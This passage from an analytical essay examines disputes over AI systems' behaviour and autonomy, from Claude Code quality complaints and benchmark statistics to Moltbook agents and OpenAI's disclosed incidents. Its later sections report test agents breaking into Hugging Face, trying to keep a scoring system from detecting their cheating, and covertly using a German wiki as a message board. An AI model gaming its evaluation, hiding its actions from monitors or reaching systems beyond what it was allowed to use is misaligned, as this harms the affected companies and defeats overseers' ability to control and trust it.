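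Another commenter proposed a more ordinary explanation. The reporting team had run dozens of agents at once, and the agents might have tangled the code so badly that any model would struggle with it.

### The first denials

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the same thread that hiding the thinking changed only the display, but that two other changes had probably affected what people saw. Since February 9, a feature called adaptive thinking had let the model determine how long to think, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium. Anyone who wanted more thinking could raise the setting again.

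Cherny answered the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code by writing on X, "This is false." He pointed out that the changelog and a message inside the product had both announced the new default. His colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on April 11 that the company did not degrade its models to cope with demand. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic also denied any link to a shortage of computing power or to Mythos, its unreleased model.

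But Cherny had also read five transcripts that a user had sent in, and they did not fit his first explanation. Writing as bcherny, he reported that every request in them had used high effort, yet the agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. He blamed adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user said this made a huge difference, while another got similarly poor results.

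If Cherny was right about those transcripts, the people who blamed a hidden throttle underestimated the system's autonomy. The model itself had chosen how much to think on each turn, although Anthropic had given it that choice.

Users ran other tests of mixed quality. One set effort to the maximum, turned adaptive thinking off, and said the old performance came back but the usage allowance ran out 40% faster. Another counted the swear words in their messages to Claude and found 2.1 times as many per message as in the previous three weeks. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," the user wrote. Several people who gave the agent small, well-defined tasks had noticed nothing wrong.

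### How little one benchmark proved

On April 12 BridgeMind posted results from its BridgeBench test of how often models make things up, in which Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. BridgeMind said this "just proved" the model was "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened.

Any model's score varies by chance, and the usual yardstick for the variation is the standard error of the difference between two scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give the formula. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks, and each task counts as simply right or wrong, it becomes:

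SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Suppose for illustration that each run had 30 tasks. Then:

1. First run: 0.833 × 0.167 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.0046
2. Second run: 0.683 × 0.317 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.0072
3. Standard error: √0.0118 ≈ 0.109, or 10.9 percentage points
4. The fall in standard errors: 15 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 1.4

Researchers usually want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors before they treat chance as an unlikely explanation, so even this imaginary comparison would fall short. The real comparison was weaker because, as software and AI researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out, the first run had only six tasks and the second had 30. Evan-dong, in *Opus 4.6 Hallucination Rate Hit 33%*, describes the benchmark as 30 tasks containing 175 questions, so six tasks would contain about 35 questions.

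| What counts as one trial | Standard error | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks in each run (illustrative) | 10.9 points | 1.4 standard errors |
| 6 tasks, then 30 (actual) | 17.4 points | 0.9 standard errors |
| About 35 questions, then 175 | 7.2 points | 2.1 standard errors |

The apparent decline in the last row depends on treating every question as independent. Questions about the same piece of code are not independent, since a model that misreads the code will probably get several wrong. The right figure therefore lies between 0.9 and 2.1. Bowyer and colleagues also found that this standard method usually makes error bars too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. One of the methods they recommend instead, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 44% to 97% for a model that gets five out of six tasks right.

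The two runs also used different sets of tasks. On the six tasks they shared, Calcraft found that the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer. (His figure for the first run differs from BridgeMind's, so they may have scored it differently.) If the model scored 85.4% on those six tasks and 68.3% on all 30, it averaged about 64% on the other 24, so BridgeMind had mostly measured the effect of adding harder tasks.

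Better trackers have the same problem with small samples. The one people were discussing in January ran 50 tasks a day and counted a daily change as significant only if it reached 14 percentage points. That threshold is about the 95% margin of error for 50 tasks, since 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14. A tracker would need about 2,900 independent tasks in each run to detect a fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five, or fewer if both runs used the same tasks.

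### Anthropic's account of April 23

On April 23 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Started | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Less thinking unless the user raised the setting |
| Bug in a feature that cleared old thinking from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | The agent kept forgetting why it had done things |
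| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 | April 20 | A 3% drop on one internal test |

The bug explains why people's experiences differed so much. Anthropic had meant to clear old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the harness cleared it on every later turn of that session. Someone who finished each job in one sitting would never have triggered the bug. Willison's blog note on Anthropic's post, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), mentions 11 such sessions left open at the time and estimates that Willison spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

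Anthropic's own tests missed all of this at first, and the customers with the messiest working habits had better evidence than the engineers. The bug got past human reviewers, automated checks and staff who used the product every day. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, hid it.

By Anthropic's dates, the famous benchmark result came at the wrong time. BridgeMind got its low score on April 12, when none of the three problems was active, and its high score the week before, when at least one was. The dates may not hold for everyone, because the changelog entry that VentureBeat cites for April 7 restores high effort for business and API customers and doesn't mention individual subscribers. (The API is the direct connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model.)

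The account also leaves part of the complaint unexplained. Laurenzo's report put most of the fall in reasoning in February, before any of the three changes. Adaptive thinking arrived that month, and Cherny had blamed it for some bad answers, but Anthropic's post doesn't discuss it. One Hacker News commenter also reported the same decline in Opus 4.6 through GitHub Copilot, a rival product. Anthropic says its API was never affected. If so, either something else had changed in Copilot or the commenter was mistaken.

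### Who was right

| Claim | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code became worse | Users | Right |
| It forgot things and used up allowances too fast | Users | Right about the forgetting; Anthropic thinks the same bug caused the second problem |
| BridgeBench proved that the model was weaker | BridgeMind | Wrong |
| Thinking fell by 67% in February | Laurenzo | Undecided |
| Anthropic cut quality to save computing power | Users | Undecided |
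| The company announced the lower effort setting | Anthropic | Right, though many users missed it |
| Hiding the thinking did not reduce it | Anthropic | Undecided; outsiders can't check |
| Settings and display changes explained the complaints | Anthropic, early April | Wrong, because the bug was active |
| It never degrades models to cope with demand | Anthropic | Undecided |

People can agree that a system changed and still disagree about what the change means. In another complaint, a user who analyzed nearly 120,000 requests concluded that Claude Code had begun to discard stored text after five minutes instead of an hour, which made long sessions more expensive. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had made this change on purpose on March 6, but said it was an improvement.

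Anthropic really was short of computing power. The company said demand had "stretched" its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "difficulties with compute" after planning for tenfold growth and getting eightyfold (Fortune, 2026). The company raised Claude Code's limits when it secured a large new data center that month (The Next Web, *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits*).

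None of this shows why Anthropic made the changes in March. Lower effort uses fewer tokens, so it saves the company computing power whatever the motive. Anthropic cited long delays and users' complaints about how quickly they used up their allowance. A shortage of computing power would make both problems worse, and the engineers could have been thinking about users as well as costs. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* called latency "a convenient excuse" for clearing idle sessions, but had no more evidence than anyone else.

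The admission did not restore trust. Nolan reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the earlier replies and that speculation about computing power continued. An engineering executive quoted in LeadDev noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user said the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic had announced its removal. InfoQ took the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five supposed faults at once, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered.

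In June Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5's answers less effective when people asked for help with building advanced AI, without telling them at the time. This was close to what its critics had suspected. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the model's technical documentation disclosed the practice. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company retreated after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

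The episode shows that hidden limits of this kind are technically possible and that Anthropic was willing to use them, so similar suspicions are now more plausible than before. It doesn't show that the April denial was false, because the stated purpose of the limits was to restrict what the model could do for AI development, not to save computing power.

### Hidden limits on reach

Social media users had a similar dispute for years over "shadowbanning", in which a platform limits how many people see someone's posts without telling that person. Kelley Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their online discussions for *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"* (2021), whose title echoes a denial by the head of Instagram. She coined the term "black box gaslighting" to describe how a platform's flat denial can make people doubt something they have correctly observed, because only the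 platform knows how its software works.

In 2018 Twitter stated that it did not shadowban, which it defined as making posts invisible to everyone except their author. In the same statement, it explained that it ranked some accounts' posts lower, and that followers might have to do more work to find them. Many users would have called that a shadowban too, so the denial, though true under Twitter's definition, was no use to people worried about lower ranking.

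Outsiders could test whether Twitter was shadow banning accounts because they could check how an account appeared to other users. Erwan Le Merrer, Benoît Morgan and Gilles Trédan checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2021). Twitter had attributed some missing accounts to a bug. The researchers found that restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another, which would be very unlikely if a bug had affected accounts at random.

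Clustering doesn't reveal the purpose of the restrictions, though. People who interact tend to behave alike, so a rule against spam would also produce clusters. For *Silenced on Social Media* (2023), Kokil Jaidka, Subhayan Mukerjee and Yphtach Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that restrictions were rare overall but more common for accounts that behaved like bots. Twitter also tended to push down replies from people who posted offensive or political tweets, whether they were on the left or the right. Users were right that hidden limits existed, but the audit does not support the popular belief that Twitter was targeting one side.

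In December 2022, Twitter's new owner gave journalists internal documents showing that staff could put accounts on lists such as "Do Not Amplify". The documents showed people making deliberate choices about particular accounts, which neither audit could show. But they were a selection, so they give little evidence of how often this happened.

### The model that changed in the middle of a conversation

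In late September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that the service was sending some of their messages to a different model. Many of them had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth they liked, and noticed that replies to emotional messages had become cooler and more cautious. They repeated messages with and without emotional wording, and some found out which model had answered by inspecting the data the website sent to their browsers.

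Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed within days that OpenAI was testing a system that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a model he said was better suited to them. OpenAI had announced on September 2 that it would soon do this when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had picked. Users objected that much milder messages also triggered the switch.

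They identified this change faster and more precisely than the Claude Code users did, largely because they could read the model's name in browser data. The name didn't show why OpenAI had made the change, so they still disagreed about the reason. OpenAI said it was safety, but some users suspected that the company wanted to wean them off a model it no longer wished to run.

A label showing which model answered helps only if testers look for it. Claude Code later sent flagged requests for Fable 5 to an older model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs could attribute one model's work to the other.

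### Workers who pool their records

Gig workers have more at stake than programmers because software sets their pay. In 2020 the American grocery delivery company Shipt replaced a simple pay formula with one that workers could not see. Willy Solis, an organizer, began collecting screenshots of other workers' pay. Dan Calacci, then a researcher at MIT, built a tool that extracted the figures from screenshots sent by text message. Calacci and Alex Pentland describe the tool in *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022).

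More than 200 workers contributed, and about 40% of them were earning noticeably less than before. Nobody could have learned this from their own pay alone, and a worker who did well might have dismissed a colleague's complaint as bad luck. Unlike Laurenzo, the workers also knew the old formula, so they could calculate what each order would once have paid.

British Uber drivers used data protection law, which entitles people to copies of their own data, to get records of their trips. These records did not depend on which trips the drivers remembered or chose to report. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, used records from 258 drivers, covering about 1.5 million trips, and found that Uber's share of fares rose after it introduced more variable pricing.

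Workers can sometimes test a system by changing its inputs. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together just before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised prices, and the drivers then switched the apps back on. Because they controlled the supply and could see the price respond within minutes, they had much better evidence of the cause than they could have got by comparing pay slips.

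Most workers can't run such a test. *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman's study of freelancers on a large online platform, describes how they reacted after the platform replaced a rating they could understand with a secret formula. Some experimented to raise their scores, while others avoided anything that might lower them. Their reactions depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their scores had already dropped. Experimenting is hardest for the freelancers who most need to understand the formula, because they can't risk a bad score.

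### What dependence does to the evidence

People who rely on a system every day are good at noticing when it changes. They repeat similar work, remember what used to work, and use the system in more ways than the operator's tests cover. Their use also produces records, but Claude Code deleted session logs after 20 days by default, according to the report's self-described author, so only people who had kept theirs could compare March with January.

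Communities are less good at recognizing when a system has not changed. A developer of a different AI product wrote in the January thread that users always think a model is getting worse, even when every statistic shows otherwise. The developer had several times announced an improvement before it was live, and users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. Axios mentions the related possibility that people get used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws.

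Dependence also biases the sample. A programmer who has lost a week's work has much more reason to search the logs for signs of decline than one whose agent works well. If 40 groups retested an unchanged model, about two would find a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors by chance. One of those two would probably find a decline, and people would share that result rather than the others.

Cause and motive are harder still to establish, because the evidence is mostly inside the company. People rely instead on what they know about the operator. Those who depend on it know its price rises and outages well, so a financial explanation comes easily to mind, and it may be correct. But users could not have told from what they saw whether Anthropic's shortage of computing power caused the bad answers or merely coincided with them.

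Users could test part of the theory themselves. If Claude Code thinks less when Anthropic's servers are busy, the same few hundred tasks should go worse at peak hours than at night, and volunteers could run them at both times for several weeks. A clear difference would be strong evidence that load affects quality, but it would not show whether an engineer chose that tradeoff or failed to notice it.

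## The suspicion that AI autonomy is staged

Claude Code's users disagreed about what had gone wrong with the software, but they all accepted that software was writing the code. In other disputes, people suspect that hidden workers do a supposedly autonomous system's job or that publicists invent its exploits.

Anyone who suspects that a system's autonomy is staged when it really does act by itself is under-attributing autonomy. But the suspicion has a long history of being correct. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing machine, later known as the Mechanical Turk, which beat most of its opponents because a human player was hidden in the cabinet. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that Nate's advertised AI completed practically none of its customers' purchases and that workers in the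 Philippines and elsewhere completed them manually.

Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate how autonomous their AI systems are. Investors pay more for software than for labor, because software can serve a million more customers without a million more hours of work. Customers usually can't tell whether software or a person did the work, since they see only the finished purchase.

### Shops, apps and taxis

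Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops use cameras and sensors to track what each customer takes, so customers don't have to pay at a till. In April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its larger grocery stores, a story spread that it really relied on 1,000 people in India watching shoppers on video. The story drew on earlier reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022.

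Amazon called the reports erroneous (Wooden, 2024, *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*). An executive quoted in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) said it was "completely not true" that reviewers in India watched live shoppers, and said the workers trained the computer models. Amazon acknowledged that people checked a small minority of visits when the software could not determine what someone had bought.

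Amazon denied that people watched shoppers live, whereas The Information had reported that people reviewed sales, so both could be accurate. How autonomous the shops were depends on what share of receipts a person approved or corrected, which only Amazon knows. If it was 70%, the software was mostly drafting receipts for people to finish, but if it was 2%, the popular story was badly wrong.

The story about Builder.ai was further from the truth. The London company, backed by Microsoft, sold apps that it said an AI assistant called Natasha helped to build. After it went bankrupt in 2025, headlines claimed that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz repeated the claim in The Pragmatic Engineer, his newsletter for software engineers, and then interviewed people who had worked at the company. They told him that Builder.ai had built a real code generator on top of Claude and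 other language models, as he reports in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. He corrected his mistake in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025).

People had good reasons to believe the rumor. The company did employ many human developers to build its customers' apps, and in 2019 The Wall Street Journal had reported that it exaggerated how much of the work its AI did. But anyone who had used the code generator could have tested the rumor by timing its output, because no number of people can type several pages of working code in a few seconds.

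Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, faced the same suspicion in February 2026, after one of its executives told a Senate committee that some of its remote assistance staff were in the Philippines. Many people concluded that workers there were secretly driving the taxis. Waymo says remote workers provide information when a car requests it, such as which lane is open at a roadworks, but its software keeps control and may ignore the answer.

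Waymo also told a senator that about 70 of these remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. If the numbers are right, remote staff could be driving only a small fraction of the fleet at once. The ratio doesn't show how often a car would get stuck without help, which matters more for judging how autonomous the cars are.

The claim that "it's really just people" can therefore describe very different arrangements. Nate's workers allegedly did the whole job, Amazon's workers checked some results afterward, and Waymo's workers gave advice when a car sent a request. These cases are a good reason to ask where people are involved and what they do, without assuming that they do everything.

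### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, lets only AI agents post. Each agent belongs to a person who sets it up. Within days, agents on the site appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

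*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the findings that discredited that impression. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

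Li then tried to measure how much of the activity people had directed. Most Moltbook agents wake up on a timer, every four hours or more, read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone will post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person who tells it to post will break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Two invented agents with the same average gap show how it works:

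- Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. The coefficient is 0.16.
- Gaps of 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5 and 6 hours also have an average of 4, but a standard deviation of about 4.5. The coefficient is 1.13.

Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. These figures exclude the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times.

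The numbers are less reliable than they look. Li had no agents whose true status was known, so the main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. Li reports that irregular agents returned first and treats this as confirmation that people were operating them. But Li contradicts this in the same paper, writing that regular agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual setup. If every agent needed a person to log it in, the order of return also depends on how closely owners were watching, regardless of whether a person or the agent chose its posts.

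The timing of a post is evidence of who started it, but only weak evidence of who chose its content. Judged by timing, an advertisement that someone schedules every four hours would count as autonomous, while an agent that responds to breaking news by itself would look human-influenced. Li also found four accounts that produced 32% of the comments in the main collection period, often within seconds of one another. These accounts were clearly automated and very probably carrying out somebody's campaign.

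Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that posts alone can't show who directed a particular one. For any post an agent writes by itself, its owner could have written a private instruction that would produce the same post at the same time. They allow a partial exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. The agent then probably acted alone, but a slow response doesn't show whether it did. They add that a site could help by publishing the instructions that owners give their agents.

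Some owners give their agents precise orders, while others leave much more open. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes an MIT Technology Review article that calls the site "more puppetry than autonomy". That is a fair description of a post that someone dictated word for word, but it fits less well if the owner only wrote "be curious about philosophy" and the agent chose the subject and the words.

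The posts that became famous were probably the least representative. Li examined six themes that spread widely, including consciousness and the crustacean religion, and could not trace any of them to a clearly regular agent. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* provides weak supporting evidence. It estimates that people wrote about two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts, but it relies mostly on an AI model's assessment of the writing style.

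*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until June and found that agents' posts became more repetitive over the weeks, though a minority of agents stayed original. Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 found that owners of the more original agents tended to give them varied, personal material and to change it when the posts became dull. The sample is small and the owners volunteered, but if the pattern holds, the posts that seem most independent may be the ones that owners influenced most.

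People who judged Moltbook by its screenshots overestimated how autonomous its agents were. Those who then dismissed the whole site as a hoax probably underestimated the agents' autonomy, since thousands of them were posting on timers with hardly anyone reading.

### A company reports its own models

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

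Some people admired OpenAI's openness, but David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group that opposes the race to build more powerful AI, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," as quoted by Common Dreams. Others wondered whether to believe the story. The headline of Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, shows how widely early reactions differed.

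*Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who argued that when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is, "investors will hear how powerful it is". An earlier example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI said in February 2019 was too dangerous to release in full. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that year. This doesn't prove that the warning attracted the money, but GPT-2 looks harmless now, so there is a precedent for OpenAI overstating a danger in a way that made its technology sound impressive.

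Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, objected in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that describing a model as having gone "rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. He also thought reporters on deadline would repeat the company's version. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" and added that OpenAI was being "completely reckless" with its models. Heather Ceylan, who runs security at the software company Box, found it suspicious that both companies came out of the story looking so good.

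In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton replied to skeptics, including a Bluesky user who had told him that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and hadn't noticed for days, and law enforcement was now involved. He conceded that the company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that the benefit was worth the damage. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. This could bias him in either direction, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI but also gains when people believe that AI is powerful.

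### Three separate accusations

The skeptics were making at least three accusations, and the evidence for each is different:

- *It did not happen.* OpenAI invented the break-in, or people carried it out.
- *The company profits from telling it.* OpenAI chose to publish the story, and worded it, to impress investors or avoid blame.
- *The company was careless.* OpenAI ran a dangerous test without watching it properly.

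The accusation of carelessness contradicts the claim that nothing happened, because a company can't carelessly lose control of models that did nothing. Hutchins was angry about a real break-in, so he disagrees with the Bluesky user, though the two may sound like allies.

A company can profit from advertising a story that is true. A motive to exaggerate is still a good reason to look for other evidence, and Thickstun's argument is strong when people use it that way. Newton's reply works best against the claim that the story was invented and is much weaker against the claim that the company profits from it.

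Other evidence against a hoax was available from the start. On July 16, five days before OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, though it did not yet know whose system it was. It also alerted the FBI, according to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). OpenAI's staff first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as worried customers, to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data. A hoax would have required both companies to plan all this in advance and mislead federal investigators. Hugging Face did get favorable publicity, as Ceylan pointed out, but a company that stores other people's work has little to gain from announcing a break-in.

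### How one announcement can divide two readers

Reasonable people can still react very differently to an announcement like OpenAI's. Suppose two readers each start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a serious autonomous act occurred, meaning that an AI system did something harmful that nobody had told it to do. Both think there is a 60% chance that the company would disclose such an act if it had occurred. They disagree only about how likely the company would be to publish the same disclosure if no such act had occurred. The trusting reader puts the chance at 5%, because companies rarely admit to things that didn't happen, while the skeptical reader puts it at 50%, because frightening stories attract investors.

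| | Trusting reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| It occurred, and the company disclosed it | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| It did not occur, and the company said so anyway | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Chance that it occurred, after the disclosure | 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75% | 0.12 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 23% |

The readers' estimates were the same before the disclosure and differed by 52 percentage points afterward, though neither reader reasoned incorrectly. The trusting reader considered the announcement 12 times as likely if the act occurred as if it did not (0.6 ÷ 0.05), while the skeptic considered it only 1.2 times as likely (0.6 ÷ 0.5), so the skeptic's estimate hardly changed.

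*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, shows that people who follow the rules of probability can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, if their background beliefs differ in certain ways. That would happen here if the skeptic thought the company was more likely to publish such a story when nothing had happened than when something had. If the skeptic put the probability of publishing when nothing had happened at 0.7 instead of 0.5, their belief would fall from 20% to about 18%.

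This makes both reactions coherent, but the estimates behind them can still be unreasonable, because how often companies announce incidents that never took place is a question of fact. The Nate and Amazon cases give the skeptic less support than they seem to, because they concern companies that allegedly exaggerated what a product did every day. Inventing a break-in at a named business partner would be much riskier, so an estimate of 0.5 for that looks far too high. The estimate is easier to defend if "did not occur" includes a real break-in in which people helped the models more than the company admitted.

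### What the outside review added

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They concluded that around 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

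The reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to keep the scoring system from detecting that they had cheated. Reviewers who only wanted to please OpenAI would probably have accepted its explanation.

The reviewers' independence was limited because OpenAI had asked for the review, supplied the transcripts and restricted it to the events of July 7 to 13. Written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced a model. OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. That prompt would help show how much of the behavior the researchers had asked for.

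A review like this should bring the two readers closer together if they trust the reviewers equally. Suppose both think that reviewers would confirm a true report of an autonomous act with probability 0.9 and a false report with probability 0.1. A confirmation then moves the trusting reader from 75% to 96% and the skeptical reader from 23% to 73%. But if the skeptic suspects that reviewers chosen by the company would confirm a false report with probability 0.6, the skeptic reaches only 31%. The disagreement about the company has become a disagreement about its reviewers, so it matters how operators choose and pay outside assessors.

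The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that AI agents had improperly approached real people and companies during tests it ran itself, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). The institute is a government body with no model to sell, and readers can accept its evidence without trusting OpenAI. Its report doesn't confirm what happened at Hugging Face, but it makes such behavior less surprising. Anthropic and Meta described similar incidents involving their own models, although they have the same motive as OpenAI to sound impressive.

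The August reports most strongly supported the accusation of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI found that its training might have accidentally rewarded some of the behavior, and wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had little reason to invent evidence of its own negligence, especially in a week when the Alabama attorney general had sent it a subpoena.

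Miers (2026) combined the accusations in a Bluesky thread in September, arguing that AI companies prefer the story about rogue AI because the truth, that hurried engineers had set up their tests badly, is "actually pretty embarrassing". Miers may well be right about the companies' motives and engineering. But bad security explains only why nothing stopped the agents, and nobody has produced evidence that a person decided they should go to Hugging Face.

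### The incident OpenAI didn't announce

On September 4, Reuters reported an earlier incident that OpenAI had not made public. According to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026), OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki for programmers as a message board since May and had made more than 15,000 edits. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized behavior by AI agents.

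Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four said that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team discouraged an investigation "are false". It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. It also complained that neither Reuters nor the researchers had let it read their findings before publication.

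About half of the agents used names that suggested a connection to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence by itself because anyone can choose such a name. The researchers had better evidence in the site's visitor records. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Denies Coverup*, reports that dozens of OpenAI addresses visited the wiki in June and that the edits then stopped abruptly. OpenAI soon confirmed the connection by acknowledging what it called a misalignment incident, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, stresses that OpenAI did so only after Reuters had published the story.

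This incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI makes such stories up, because outsiders found it in public records and the company had said nothing. It also counts against the simplest version of the claim about profit, since a company that wanted as many frightening stories as possible would have published this one too. A more careful skeptic can answer that OpenAI publishes the incidents that make it look formidable and keeps quiet about the messy ones. The wiki incident fits that theory, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that companies dislike admitting to a second failure while they are still explaining the first. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament objected to leaving companies to report on themselves at all.

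The silence should also change how people interpret OpenAI's next disclosure. Both readers in the example assumed that the company would disclose a real incident with probability 0.6. If they lowered that to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the same announcement would raise the trusting reader's estimate from 20% to only 60%. The skeptical reader's estimate would fall from 20% to 13%, because the skeptic would now think the company less likely to publish such a story when a serious autonomous act has occurred (0.3) than when none has (0.5). But the wiki is a good reason to start above 20%, since it shows that agents do such things even when nobody announces them.

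### What people still disagreed about

By autumn, the argument was mostly about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, had already rejected the word in July, saying in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may go rogue when they take actions that their instructions did not spell out. They could agree on every fact about the Hugging Face incident and still disagree about whether the models had gone rogue.

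The journalist Eoin Higgins went further than Woodward. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) argues that AI can't act independently and that the word "rogue" lets companies escape responsibility. A month later, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) wrote that the agents had not really been "cheating" or "hacking", because OpenAI had not restricted them properly. OpenAI says it gave the test no direct internet access, so it had at least tried to restrict the agents. Even if it had not tried, failing to forbid an action is different from ordering it.

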